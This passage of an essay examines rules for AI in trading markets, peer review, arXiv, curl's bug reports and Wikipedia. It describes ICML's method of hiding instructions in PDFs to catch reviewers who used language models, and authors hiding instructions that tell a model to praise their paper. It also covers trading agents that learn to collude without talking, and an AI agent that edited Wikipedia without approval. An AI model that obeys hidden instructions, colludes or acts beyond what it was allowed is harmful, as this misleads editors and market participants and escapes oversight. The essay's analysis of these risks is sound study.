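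Exchanges earn money by selling fast data and space near their servers, so they have little reason to make speed worthless. But investors can sometimes choose to trade where speed matters less. On Euronext Amsterdam, continuous trading made up 65% of trading by investors and other clients in large companies in 2020, but less than 45% by 2025, because many orders had shifted to the closing auction. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) cite these figures in *The Market Is the Reward*, which tests how much market rules matter when AI agents trade.

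In a simulation of markets for contracts such as "will dataset X be released by day 12?", ten people used strong agents, ten used weak ones, and ten traded slowly for themselves. Under continuous trading, the agents acted before the slow traders at every step, and the slow traders lost an average of 3.4 units over 40 simulated markets. With batch auctions and the same agents, the slow traders gained an average of 9.2 units.

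The agents in those runs followed simple formulas. When Chen and colleagues had Claude models read the news and estimate the probabilities, batch auctions still improved the market overall but slightly reduced the slow traders' profits. The Claude models made more moderate estimates and did not trade as far ahead of the slow traders, which left less for the auctions to correct. This version had only six simulated markets, so it is weak evidence against batch auctions, but it suggests that a rule designed for very fast traders may not help people against patient, well-informed ones.

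### Collusion without communication

A speed race costs investors money, but collusion can also damage the price itself. Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji studied this in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*. In their simulations, several traders know something about an asset's value and others trade at random. A market maker, who trades with everyone, sees only the total of their orders and uses it to set the price.

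If informed traders buy heavily, they reveal what they know and the price rises until little profit remains. They would all earn more if they all held back, but each is tempted to trade more than the others. The simulated traders used reinforcement learning, trying different actions and repeating the profitable ones. They learned to hold back without exchanging messages.

In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) describe one way trading algorithms can keep prices away from competitive levels. An algorithm sometimes loses money on a large order because of random trading. It then rates large orders as bad and rarely tries them again, so it never corrects the mistake. When every algorithm makes this mistake, they all trade cautiously and profit from it. Hadfield and Koh also discuss research showing that forcing algorithms to keep experimenting can push prices back towards competitive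 levels.

These are simulations, but pricing algorithms may have had a similar effect in real markets. When German petrol stations began using them around 2017, profit margins in areas with two or three stations rose only where every station had adopted one.

A conduct rule against collusion by trading algorithms is hard to write because competition law mostly punishes agreements, and algorithms can collude without one. Human traders who independently decide to compete less are usually acting lawfully too. Regulators could judge an algorithm by its results in tests before release, as they already do for its stability. The tests would have to include several firms' algorithms trading together, since collusion requires more than one participant.

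### Prediction markets and brokers

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay a fixed amount, such as $1, if an event happens. A price of 63 cents suggests roughly a 63% chance. The price is useful to people who never trade, so there's good reason to admit any trader who makes it more accurate.

Language models can probably contribute useful forecasts to prediction markets. In a three-month forecasting tournament that Chen and colleagues cite, the combined forecasts of 12 models were statistically indistinguishable from those of 925 people. Models could be especially useful on obscure questions, where few people trade and prices carry little information.

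Kalshi and Polymarket, two of the largest prediction markets, offer interfaces through which programs can trade. US enforcement has focused on conduct. Law360's *A New Wave Of Prediction Market Risk Is About To Break* (2026) reports that in spring 2026 the authorities brought cases against two people who allegedly made six- and seven-figure profits from inside information. An insider who told an AI agent to place the bet would be just as guilty. Ars Technica's *The US is betting on AI to catch insider trading* (2026) reports that the CFTC is using AI to search for insider trades.

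The gains from automation can be substantial. The "yes" and "no" contracts on a question sometimes cost 97 cents together, and because one of them will pay a dollar, anyone who buys both is sure of three cents' profit. *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (2025), by Oriol Saguillo and colleagues, estimates that traders made about $40 million on Polymarket in a year from price mismatches of this general kind. The estimate doesn't separate programs from people, though programs are well suited to watching thousands of contracts for such gaps.

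US brokers also distinguish between the ways software connects to accounts. Charles Schwab blocks AI agents that log in to customers' accounts, but it has offered customers an interface for their own trading programs. This distinction is sensible because a broker can limit or cancel a program's access without locking the customer out.

### When one side has the better agent

On an exchange, a small investor gets the market price without bargaining, but when two people's agents haggle over a used bicycle, the price depends heavily on who is trading.

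In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), AI agents traded goods on behalf of 69 of the company's employees. Claude interviewed each employee about what they wanted to buy and sell, and the agents then bargained without consulting them. Anthropic ran the market four times, twice with Claude Opus 4.5 representing everyone and twice with each person having an even chance of getting the weaker Haiku 4.5 instead. The employees exchanged the goods sold in one of the Opus-only runs, in which the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

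On average, Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku did, and paid $2.45 less when buying. The median price was only $12. A broken folding bike sold for $65 when Opus was the seller's agent and $38 when Haiku was. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference.

People hardly noticed a difference between the two models, rating their deals almost equally fair, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred their results with Haiku, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

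Nobody in the experiment bargained for themselves, so it can't show whether people represented by Haiku would have done better negotiating for themselves. Skilled human negotiators also beat unskilled ones, and barring agents would bring that inequality back. A fixed price would protect the weaker side more reliably. Disclosing which model each side uses might also help, though few buyers would know how to use the information.

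Better market rules can also widen the gap between people with stronger and weaker AI models. In one part of their simulation, Chen and colleagues varied how the market paid for news about each contract. When it paid only for new evidence, people represented by a stronger Claude model earned 12.5 units more than those represented by Haiku. When it paid for every report, including repeats, the difference was 2.9 units, too small to distinguish from chance. Paying for repeats also caused more contracts to be settled wrongly in the simpler version, so it would be a poor way to make the market fairer.

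### When a market should still exclude AI

Human losses to machines are a weak reason to ban AI from a public exchange, because amateurs also lose to human professionals and speed races cost an ordinary saver little. The reason is stronger when a market exists to collect what particular people know. For example, a company might run a market with small prizes to learn whether its staff expect a product to be late. AI agents that knew only public information could win prizes meant to reward staff for sharing what they had seen.

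Correlated failure is more serious because the losses reach people who never traded. Humans panic together as well, but thousands of copies of one model may make the same mistake within a second. The ECB simulated investors deciding whether to withdraw money from a fund. Agents trained by a simple form of reinforcement learning were prone to extreme runs. Language models were less prone to them but behaved unpredictably, so a ban on "AI" would apply the same rule to systems that fail in different ways.

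Current rules are poorly suited to this risk because each firm tests its own systems. Ten firms could each pass with the same underlying model, and if they all used their kill switches at once, the market might lose most of its buyers. Regulators could require firms to report which models they rely on, and cap the share of trading that depends on any one model. If a model started to fail across many firms, regulators would be justified in temporarily suspending it, and they would have a much clearer reason than for a general ban.

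The best case for permanent exclusion is an autonomous AI system that no person or firm is responsible for. Such a system could hold cryptocurrency and trade on an exchange that requires neither a broker nor identification. If it manipulated prices, a regulator might find no one to fine and no one able to switch it off. A market is right to refuse such a system until a person or firm accepts responsibility for its orders, and it should refuse an anonymous human on the same terms.

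## Peer review

In peer review, researchers judge their colleagues' work before a journal or conference publishes it or an agency funds it, and the authors often get a chance to reply. An editor deciding whether to publish a paper needs reasons as well as a verdict, unlike a trader, who can use a market price without knowing who set it or why.

The editor relies on each reviewer to be answerable for their judgement, which means explaining it when asked and changing it if the authors show that it is wrong. Reviewers also owe the authors confidentiality, because an unpublished idea is easy to steal. And they should judge independently, since three opinions are worth more than one only if they don't all come from the same source.

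A language model can undermine peer review even if it reviews papers well. A reviewer who pastes a paper into a chatbot sends it to an outside company, and a reviewer who signs a review the chatbot wrote may be unable to defend it. If three reviewers consult the same model, the editor may get the same opinion from all three.

### ICML's two policies

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) reviews full papers, so acceptance there counts as publication. Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026) report in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* that submissions rose from 6,538 in 2023 to 24,661 in 2026. To find enough reviewers, ICML requires that one author of each submission be nominated as a "reciprocal reviewer".

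ICML banned language models from reviewing in 2025, then surveyed past reviewers before deciding what to do next. *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews* (Agarwal, Dudik et al., 2025) reports the results. The first survey offered a choice between two levels of AI help, and several of the 150 people who replied asked why a complete ban wasn't an option. The second survey included one and drew 74 replies. Both samples were small, but they show a real split. As reviewers, about 40% of those who answered the second survey strongly preferred the ban, and about 30% strongly preferred to have AI help. As authors, about half would insist on the ban for their own papers. About 40% said that losing AI help with writing would hamper them and might make them stop reviewing.

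ICML therefore adopted both rules. Policy A forbade language models at every stage, apart from inadvertent use in tools such as search engines and spell checkers. Policy B let reviewers use a model to understand the paper, find related work and polish their own text. They could not ask it to summarise the paper, list its strengths and weaknesses, suggest questions for the authors or write the review. The model also had to be "privacy-compliant", which ICML defined as not training on users' data and storing it only for a limited time.

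Authors could require Policy A or allow Policy B. Reviewers stated a preference, and ICML then assigned each of them one policy for all the papers they reviewed. Only reviewers assigned to Policy A could review a paper that required it, while a paper that allowed Policy B could have reviewers under either policy. Anyone who required Policy A for their own paper had to be willing to review under it.

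Authors required Policy A for 29.4% of papers in the main track. Among reviewers, 16.2% preferred A, 33.9% preferred B and the rest would accept either. Area chairs supervise the reviewers and recommend decisions, but ICML did not tell them which policy each paper followed. Mao (2026), an area chair, calls this "somewhat confusing" in *ICML 2026 Area Chair Experience*.

### How ICML caught 506 reviewers

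ICML enforced Policy A with text that a person would not see. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues explain the method in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*:

1. The organisers compiled a dictionary of 170,000 phrases and drew two at random for each paper.
2. They hid an instruction in the paper's PDF telling any language model that read it to include both phrases in the review.
3. They searched the submitted reviews for each paper's pair of phrases.
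4. A person checked every match, in case the reviewer had noticed the instruction and was merely mentioning it.

A dictionary of that size gives more than 14 billion possible pairs, so an honest reviewer is extremely unlikely to use the right one by chance. ICML put the chance of even one false accusation among all its Policy A reviews at 1 in 10,000. This method is therefore far less likely to accuse an innocent person than the statistical tests used in chess.

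The check found 795 offending reviews by 506 reviewers. ICML deleted these reviews and removed 51 reviewers who had used a model for more than half of their reviews. It also rejected the 497 papers that depended on the 398 reciprocal reviewers among the 506.

ICML's check missed many other reviewers who used a model. The phrases appear in a review only if the reviewer gives the model the PDF, the model follows the instruction to include them, and the reviewer leaves them in. Most models followed the instruction more than 80% of the time in ICML's trials, but the trick was public knowledge for nearly the whole review period. The check flagged about 1.5% of Policy A reviews. In an anonymous survey afterwards, which excluded the people ICML had caught, 22.5% of Policy A reviewers said they had used a model anyway.

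### Using AI or breaking a promise?

ICML said it penalized the reviewers for breaking rules they had agreed to, and it did not judge the quality of their reviews. The same check flagged about 2.9% of Policy B reviews, nearly twice the rate under the other policy, but ICML penalized none of those reviewers. Some may have broken Policy B by letting the model write for them, but others may only have asked it to polish a draft while the PDF was open, which was allowed.

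The promise matters to some extent because reviewers had a real choice. According to Agarwal and colleagues, ICML did not assign Policy A to anyone who had strongly preferred Policy B. Many authors were also relying on the promise. A reviewer who demanded a human reading of their own paper and then gave someone else's to a chatbot was accepting a benefit while refusing to provide it to others.

This argument is weaker for some of the people ICML punished. Policy A reviewers also read papers whose authors had allowed Policy B. A reviewer who used a model to clarify a theorem in one of those papers broke a promise to the conference, but the paper's authors had never asked for that promise. The penalty was the same, and it also punished the reviewer's co-authors who had done nothing wrong. Removing the reviewer and barring them from submitting next year would have been fairer to the co-authors,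 though perhaps less of a deterrent.

A rule isn't worth having just because reviewers promised to follow it. If ICML had made its reviewers promise to write their reviews with pen and paper, breaking that promise would also have been dishonest, but the rule would still have been silly. Policy A needs another justification, such as better reviews or respect for authors who want a human reader.

### Did the ban make a difference?

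ICML built an experiment into its matching system. Of the 16,877 papers whose authors allowed Policy B, it randomly assigned 1,686 to Policy A. Kim and colleagues compared these with the rest. The acceptance rate was 27.0% under Policy A and 26.5% under Policy B, and average scores were 3.31 and 3.32 on a scale from 1 to 6. Reviews under Policy B were about 7% longer. Area chairs rated them 0.08 points higher on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5, and adjusting for length removed about half of that difference.

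ICML also randomly assigned 1,920 willing reviewers to one policy or the other. On 940 papers that had a review from each group, the scores were again almost identical, and this time the area chairs' ratings were too.

These results compare two policies, but many reviewers didn't follow the one they were assigned. Pangram, a program that tries to detect AI-generated text, classified 48.2% of sampled reviews from the randomised Policy A group as human-written, against 35.4% from the Policy B group. If Pangram is right, AI use differed between the groups by only about 13 percentage points. If using AI raised a reviewer's score by 0.4 points, the average scores would then differ by only 0.05 points, too little for the experiment to detect. But the gap was much larger in reviewers' own reports, with 22.5% saying they used AI under Policy A and 91.5% under Policy B. If those reports are right,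 the same effect would make the average scores differ by nearly 0.3 points, which the experiment would have detected.

The experiment gives no sign that the ban improved decisions or that Policy B harmed them. It provides much less evidence about reviews that a model writes from start to finish, because reviewers mostly reported using models to polish text and understand papers.

Policy B was also harder to follow than it looked. Of the reviewers surveyed under it, 36.5% admitted using a model in at least one forbidden way, most often to ask for feedback ideas or questions. Among the same reviewers, 40.7% had used a model to check technical correctness, which the policy did not clearly address. Asking a model whether a proof is valid can help a reviewer understand the paper, but it is also a large part of judging it.

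### Disclosure at ICLR

Other venues draw the line in different places. Kim and colleagues group them roughly as follows:

| What reviewers may use a model for | Examples |
|---|---|
| Nothing | CVPR 2026, ECCV 2026 |
| Improving their language | CHI, Nature, PNAS |
| Language and background understanding | NeurIPS 2025, ACL Rolling Review |
| No specific use ruled out, but reviewers must disclose it | ICLR 2026, COLM 2026 |

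In 2026, the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) required reviewers to declare any use of a language model and held them responsible for the result. A review written entirely by a model was not automatically an offence, but it became one if it contained falsehoods or if the reviewer had leaked the paper to get it.

When authors complained about AI-generated reviews, ICLR used detection software only to decide which reviews its area chairs should look at. The penalties, which could include rejection of the reviewer's own papers, were for false claims, invented references and very poor work. This is a conduct rule, and it does well on the substitution test because a person who invents a reference without AI deserves the same treatment.

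Rules on AI use have not kept AI-generated reviews out of peer review. *ICLR, LLM-Generated Reviews, and What the Data Shows* gives Pangram's estimate that AI had fully generated 21% of ICLR's reviews, while warning that such classifiers are imperfect. Workload was probably part of the cause. ICLR had given reviewers five papers each and two weeks to review them, according to Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025). Many ICML reviewers who admitted improper use also blamed the number of papers, so a cap on submissions might improve compliance more than a stricter rule would.

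Reviewers with the most to hide have the least reason to follow a disclosure rule. ICLR's 2027 *Policy on LLM use for writing reviews or meta reviews* requires more than disclosure. Anyone who uses a model to write or edit a review must also submit their own original assessment and what they typed into the model. Senior organisers can then compare the two versions of the review. ICLR suggests that reviewers "consider skipping the LLM" and submit the original. A dishonest reviewer could still have a model write the "original", but would have to lie about it explicitly. The rule also requires honest reviewers to form an opinion before asking a model for help.

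### Confidentiality and the NIH ban

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, has the best-known ban. NIH's *The Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence Technologies is Prohibited* (2023) forbids reviewers to use language models to analyse grant applications or write critiques of them, because reviewers can't know where an AI tool sends, stores or later uses the application. Reviewers may ask for an exception for technology they need because of a disability. Those who break confidentiality can lose their role, be barred from government funding and, in serious cases, be prosecuted.

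This passes the substitution test easily, because NIH reviewers may not show an application to a colleague either. An applicant whose best idea reaches a competitor suffers the same loss however the idea got out.

But a model that runs on the reviewer's own computer doesn't send the application to anyone else. Science reported in July 2023 that scientists pointed this out as soon as NIH announced the ban, and that NIH replied that it expected to provide more guidance. In May 2026, NIH repeated the ban on generative AI in critiques (NIH, 2026). ICML's Policy B, by contrast, explicitly allowed models that reviewers host themselves.

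Confidentiality therefore justifies restricting where the document goes, but NIH's rule restricts what kind of software reads it. A broader rule may still be easier to apply. ICML's organisers admitted that they could not realistically check whether reviewers used privacy-compliant tools, and a careless reviewer might think that a private browser window was enough. NIH could solve this by supplying an approved model. ARPA-H, another US health funder, is already trying something similar. According to its *Use of AI tools in IGoR proposal reviews*, secure language models will help to organise and summarise initial submissions to one of its programmes, while people make all the decisions.

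*Using AI in Peer Review Is a Breach of Confidentiality*, from the NIH Center for Scientific Review, also argues that the agency invites reviewers for their "individual expertise and opinion", and that a model trained on published work would make opinions more alike. This objection is about independence, so it would apply even to a perfectly secure local model.

### Conferences that commission AI reviews

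The 2026 AAAI Conference on Artificial Intelligence gave all 22,977 papers that reached full review one review labelled as AI-generated, alongside at least two human ones. The AI review contained no score or recommendation and did not replace a human reviewer. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026) describe the system in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*. It examined each paper in five stages, covering areas such as correctness and significance, and could run code and search the web. It then criticised and revised its own draft. Generating all the reviews took less than a day and cost under a dollar per paper.

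In 5,834 survey responses, authors and committee members rated the AI reviews above the human ones on six of nine criteria. The largest advantage was in finding technical errors, at 0.67 points on a five-point scale. Respondents also thought the AI reviews contained more technical errors and more nitpicking than the human ones. The most common complaint in written comments was poor judgement of a paper's novelty and importance.

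Authors liked the AI reviews more than committee members did, possibly because an AI review could not recommend rejection and so gave authors less cause to resent it. People also chose whether to respond. Still, 46.6% of reviewers and chairs agreed that the AI had found problems a human would have struggled to catch, and 49.4% agreed that it had missed points a human would probably have caught.

Biswas and colleagues also tested the system on 783 copies of published papers, each with an error that a language model had inserted. It found 63.9% of the errors, against 42.9% for a model given a single prompt. It did best on correctness, at 76.4%, and worst on significance, at 44.8%. The test didn't include human reviewers, and errors made by a model may be unusually easy for another model to find. But human reviewers aren't very good at finding errors either. In an earlier experiment that Kim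 and colleagues cite, only one of 79 human reviews noticed a flaw that researchers had planted in a paper.

Human reviewers also disagree a lot with each other, so a model that disagrees with one of them isn't necessarily wrong. Weixin Liang and colleagues compared GPT-4, now a very old model, with human reviewers in *Can Large Language Models Provide Useful Feedback on Research Papers?* (2024). For papers in Nature journals, about 31% of GPT-4's points matched those of a given human reviewer, while two human reviewers matched on about 29%.

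AI can also help without giving an opinion on the paper. In a randomised trial on more than 20,000 reviews at ICLR 2025, an AI agent offered some reviewers feedback on what they had written. Kim and colleagues report that 27% of those who received feedback revised their reviews, and that evaluators who didn't know which version was which found the revised ones more informative. ICML's organisers kept AI further from the decision. Before the 2026 deadline, a Google tool gave authors private feedback on about 4,500 papers, and ICML never showed that feedback to reviewers.

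Inaccuracy is therefore a poor reason for a lasting ban, though it may still be a reason to keep models from judging a paper's significance. The journal TMLR has tested several AI reviewers and is now deploying one to check whether papers are sound.

### Signing a review that a machine wrote

ICML and ICLR hold reviewers fully responsible for whatever they submit. This ensures that somebody can be punished, but answerability requires more. Judges often sign opinions their clerks drafted, and they can answer for those opinions if they decided the case and understand the reasoning. A reviewer who has read the paper, reached a view and let a model write it up is in much the same position. A reviewer who hasn't read the paper can accept the penalty for a bad review but can't tell whether the review is bad.

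The difference becomes clear when the authors reply, for example, that the reviewer has misread their main theorem. A reviewer who understood the criticism can check it and perhaps withdraw it, but one who didn't has to ask the model again and pass on its answer. The model might well give a better answer than a tired human would, but in that case it would be simpler for the conference to run the model itself and label the result, as AAAI did, than to pretend that a person had made the judgement.

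In Kim and colleagues' survey, 82.6% of reviewers who used AI said they would stand behind every substantive claim in their reviews. About one in six would hesitate over at least some claims. Kim and colleagues did not ask reviewers who worked without AI the same question, and some of them might hesitate too.

Some researchers object to AI reviews however good they are. Among those who had not used a model, 11.8% of ICML reviewers and 22.0% of area chairs said that reviewing is a job for peers, not machines. One reviewer wanted to give other people's papers the personal attention they hoped for in return. Better models don't weaken this objection. But it concerns what authors are owed, and authors can waive that, as they did for about 70% of ICML papers by allowing Policy B. The objection supports giving authors a choice more than it supports a ban for everyone.

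### When several reviewers use one model

An editor asks for several reviews so that one person's mistakes don't decide the outcome. How well this works depends on whether the reviewers make the same mistakes. If *n* reviewers are equally accurate and the correlation between any two reviewers' errors is *ρ*, their average is as reliable as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

fully independent reviewers. With four reviewers and a correlation of 0.1, that is about 3.1 reviewers. With a correlation of 0.7, it is only 1.3, so the conference has collected four reviews and got little more than one.

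By the substitution test, the problem is clearly not specific to AI, because an editor would be just as unhappy if all four reviewers had phoned the same professor. But AI makes it easier for reviewers to rely on the same source without anyone arranging it. ChatGPT accounted for 53.1% of the tools that ICML reviewers named, Claude for 22.6% and Gemini for 15.3%. If those figures reflect actual use, two AI-using reviewers picked at random would use the same brand of model more than a third of the time.

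ICML's experiment allows a rough check on whether this has already done damage. If shared errors had pushed reviewers of the same paper in the same direction, papers' average scores should have varied more under Policy B than under Policy A. They varied slightly less, with a standard deviation of 0.72 under Policy B and 0.74 under Policy A. This is mildly reassuring, though models could also have hidden the effect by pulling every score towards the middle.

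Prompt injection is a more worrying source of shared error because it is deliberate. ICML used it to catch reviewers, but authors can also use it by hiding an instruction to praise the paper. If three of the four reviewers paste the PDF into a model, one hidden sentence could make all three reviews favourable. ICLR treats such an instruction as attempted collusion, and if it produces a favourable review, the reviewer is guilty as well. ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* allows the conference to reject all of an author's papers for hiding such an instruction, even if some co-authors didn't know about it.

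Peer review can include AI and still keep reviewers' opinions independent. A conference could screen a paper for hidden instructions, commission one AI review of it, and have area chairs count that review as a single opinion, however long it is. Human reviewers would submit their own assessments before seeing it. NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, is testing a different arrangement. It randomly assigns volunteers to review alone or with one of two versions of a built-in model, and it logs everything they ask the model. The logs could show which opinions started with the model, but they won't capture what reviewers ask another chatbot in a separate window, which the ICML survey suggests many would do.

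## Submissions, bug reports and open-source contributions

Peer reviewers are overworked mainly because so many papers arrive. Preprint servers, free software projects and Wikipedia have a similar problem, since they take work from almost anyone and rely largely on volunteers to check it. For years they hardly needed to check who was contributing, because writing a paper or tracking down a bug took so long that few people bothered unless they had something worth sending.

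### Effort as a filter

Suppose an entry costs *c* to prepare, has a probability *p* of success, and brings its author a prize worth *V* if it succeeds. It is worth submitting when

pV > c, or p > c / V.

If a prize is worth 100 hours of work and an entry takes 40 hours, entering makes sense only for people with at least a 40% chance of winning. If AI cuts the work to one hour, it makes sense for anyone with at least a 1% chance.

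Reading an entry takes the same time however quickly it was prepared. In a hypothetical pool of 1,000 possible entries, 100 have a 60% chance of success and 900 have a 5% chance. When an entry takes 40 hours to prepare, people submit only the 100 strong ones, and about 60 succeed. If readers spend three hours on each entry, they spend five hours per success. When an entry takes one hour to prepare, people submit all 1,000 and about 105 succeed, but readers spend nearly 29 hours per success. The extra entries include about 45 good ones that nobody would have sent before, which benefits anyone with enough time to read them all.

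Reviewing AI-generated reports can cost far more than producing them. Stenberg (2026), in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, quotes an example from Contrast Security, a company that sells security software. An AI scan of a large business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Reviewing them at half an hour each would cost $128,000 in engineers' time. Readers also can't judge a paper as quickly, because polished presentation used to suggest a careful author and, Singh (2025) argues, no longer does.

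A fee can restore the filter without anyone asking who wrote the entry. But the fee would have to be worth 39 hours to bring the threshold back to 40%, which is a lot to charge people with good work. A deposit that authors get back if they succeed takes less from them. With a deposit *D*, an entry is worth submitting when pV > c + (1 − p)D, so a deposit worth 65 hours restores the 40% threshold. An author with a 90% chance of success then expects to lose only 6.5 hours' worth, and one with a 5% chance about 62. But a deposit paid in money will also keep out people who have good work and little cash.

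If a cap allows each author two submissions, someone with ten papers will send the best two, but someone with a single weak paper will still send it. Caps should therefore work well when a few people send most of the weak entries, and badly when thousands of people send one each.

### Two papers a month

arXiv, the largest preprint server, publishes papers before peer review. It received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, explains that there used to be a "practical limit" on how fast people could produce papers, and volunteer moderators restrained anyone well above it. On 1 October 2026 arXiv set a limit for everyone, of two submissions per calendar month and three active submissions at a time. Authors may still use AI if they disclose it. Boboris calls the limit a stopgap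 while arXiv improves its moderation.

Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, said that a relatively small proportion of authors were sending many poor papers and delaying everyone else's by days or weeks (Gault, 2026). If so, a cap on submissions per author is the right tool. But *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reports that arXiv received a record 42,152 submissions in October, about 4% more than in September. Average growth over the previous two years had been about 3% a month. These figures give no sign that the cap has slowed growth, though one month is little evidence and moderators may be getting fewer bad papers from the same people.

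The cap on submissions per person is also easy to get round, because it counts a paper only against the person who submits it. The astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to have different co-authors submit their papers. Paper mills, businesses that produce papers for sale, could do the same.

arXiv has a separate penalty for carelessness. Authors risk a year's suspension if a paper contains "incontrovertible evidence of hallucinatory AI generation", such as citations to papers that don't exist, as CERN Courier (2026) reported. Like ICLR's penalties for invented references in reviews, this is a conduct rule. It won't catch a paper that is accurate and pointless.

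### Five papers and a video

For 2027, the Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading computer science conference, limits each author to five submissions. It also adds work to each submission by requiring a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which an author explains the paper. Authors and reviewers may use AI if they disclose it, but all listed authors must be human.

According to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, the reason is that AI has made it much easier to write papers that solve important problems without understanding them, and people who do this would probably be unable to answer questions at the conference. A video is a clever deterrent because an author who understands the proof can record a talk fairly quickly, while one who doesn't has to learn the proof first. Sophie Huiberts, who enjoys making polished videos, spends half a week on each, according to *The STOC Video*,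 but the 2027 rules don't require polish.

Reviewers don't have to watch the video, but STOC's *Author Video Instructions* let them reject a paper for a poor talk alone. STOC could therefore reject a correct proof of a famous conjecture because its authors can't explain it. That would be perverse for a journal, whose readers mainly need the proof. The rule makes more sense for a conference because people travel there to question the speaker, and that reason will still apply as AI improves.

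Submissions have still risen under the new rules. STOC had about 800 in each of the two previous years and expected 1,200 to 1,600 this time, or perhaps many more without the new policies. Its public list has 1,665. A limit of five papers per person can do little if most of the growth comes from people who submit one or two.

ICML, the machine-learning conference that tested two policies on AI reviewing, has tried to make authors do some of the reviewing. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues explain in *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review* that anyone who submits four or more papers must also serve as a reviewer or organiser, with some exceptions. Related papers by the same author must cite and discuss each other, which makes it harder to split one result across several papers.

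### What caps cost honest contributors

Since September 2025, NIH, the US medical research funder, has limited each researcher to six grant applications a year as a principal investigator, including resubmissions. It set the limit after some researchers submitted more than 40 in a single round. NIH also refuses applications that AI has substantially developed, but its staff can count applications much more easily than they can tell whether AI wrote them.

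Six applications are plenty for most people, but some researchers depend on grants for their own salaries. If each application independently had a 10% chance, a researcher would have a 47% chance of winning at least one grant with six applications and a 65% chance with ten. A cap of six would lower the chances for an honest applicant with ten good ideas just as it would for someone with ten AI-generated ones.

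Avasthi (2026) expects arXiv's limit of two submissions a month to burden laboratories that finish three papers together after two years' work and students posting the chapters of a thesis. Rejected papers count towards the limit, so a moderator's mistake can use up half an author's monthly allowance. The limit also puts sole authors at a disadvantage, because five co-authors can submit ten papers between them. A delay of a few weeks usually does little harm unless a rival posts the same result first.

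Avasthi argues that if a few authors cause the trouble, arXiv should act against them and leave everyone else alone. This would be fairer, but someone has to read the papers to identify those authors, and arXiv lacks the time. Avasthi's other proposal is more promising. Software would check whether a paper's statistics follow from its data, and arXiv would speed up papers that come with their data and code. If checking a paper took almost as little effort as writing one, the cap would no longer be justified. arXiv should say now what improvement would lead it to lift this temporary cap.

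A cap does little harm to newcomers, who seldom have three papers ready, and may help them if it shortens the queue. Other defences are harder on them. Since January 2026, new arXiv authors have needed an endorsement from an established author, which is a serious obstacle for someone who knows nobody in the field. Previously, an academic email address was enough. STOC's cap can also block a student whose supervisor has already used all five places. STOC reviewers now see authors' names too, which may favour famous authors.

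### When the reports are good

curl, a free program for transferring data, has billions of installations and a small team of maintainers. It used to pay people who found security flaws. By 2025 many reports were AI-generated fiction, describing functions that didn't exist and crashes that never happened. The project ended the payments at the end of January 2026, saying that they gave people "too strong incentives to find and make up 'problems' in bad faith", as quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*. In the model's terms, curl reduced *V* instead of raising *c*. It also left HackerOne, a platform for such reports, but found this a mistake and returned on 1 March, still without rewards, according to *curl security moves again* (2026).

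False reports to curl have almost disappeared since the spring, its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, wrote in *ignore the slop* (2026). Ending payments for reports may have helped, but better models probably did too, because reports kept coming and most were now accurate. In September 2025, curl was receiving three or four reports a week, and assessing one could take anything from hours to several days, according to *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (Stenberg, 2025). For part of October 2026, it received about ten a day. AI had helped with every report of the previous few months.

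A ban on AI-assisted reports would therefore have excluded all of them, including those that described real flaws, which attackers could look for with the same tools. The reason for refusing invented reports doesn't apply to correct ones. But correct reports can take longer to assess, and many describe combinations of settings that no one would use.

curl has responded by sharing out the reading. Since 26 October, people have had to report flaws of low or medium severity in public, where anyone can help to assess and fix them. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, admits that this gives attackers slightly longer to exploit them. curl also lets each contributor have only two proposed code changes open at once, whether or not they use AI, as Stenberg's newsletter *Daniel's week* (October 24, 2026) explains. That limit is easier to defend than arXiv's, because a contributor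 gets the place back as soon as the maintainers have dealt with the change.

A per-person cap on security reports would be less useful, because when anyone with a good model can find a flaw, limiting one sender mostly changes who reports it. On 5 November 2026, the curl project received 45 findings in one email from a scanning service run by the AI company Anthropic. The project had asked for the scan, but Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, thinks that other people would otherwise have found and reported the same flaws separately. By 14 November, the maintainers had confirmed five of the 45 as vulnerabilities and judged almost all the rest to be ordinary bugs, according to Stenberg's newsletter of that date. Another 25 findings arrived in early December, which the maintainers postponed until after their next release.

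### TomWikiAssist and Wikipedia's bots

Wikipedia has admitted bots for many years. A bot's operator describes its task to a group of experienced editors, runs a short trial, and is responsible for whatever the bot does. Approved bots do chores such as reverting vandalism and repairing links. Smogon partly modelled its register on Wikipedia's approval process.

In March 2026, editors of the English Wikipedia blocked an account called TomWikiAssist after finding that it was an AI agent that had been writing and editing articles without approval. Complaints then appeared on the agent's blog that editors had asked who was running the agent instead of whether its edits were any good.

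The complaint has some merit, because a true sentence with a reliable source is just as useful whoever wrote it. But volunteers have to check the source, and an agent can produce articles faster than they can check them. Wikipedia's policy passes the substitution test on this point, because it treats careless high-speed editing as disruptive even when a person does it by hand.

Requiring permission is harder to justify for an agent that writes only a few articles, because a human newcomer could do that without permission. The best reason for treating the agent differently is that its operator could leave it running, or start fifty more, at almost no cost. Asking for a trial before that happens is reasonable, and it still allows the agent to be approved.

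The approval process suits narrow tasks. If a bot repairs 50 links correctly, editors have a good idea of how it will handle the next 50,000, but they learn much less from 50 good edits by an agent that chooses its own subjects. Such an agent may never get approval unless its operator gives it a narrower job, so the process comes close to banning general-purpose agents.

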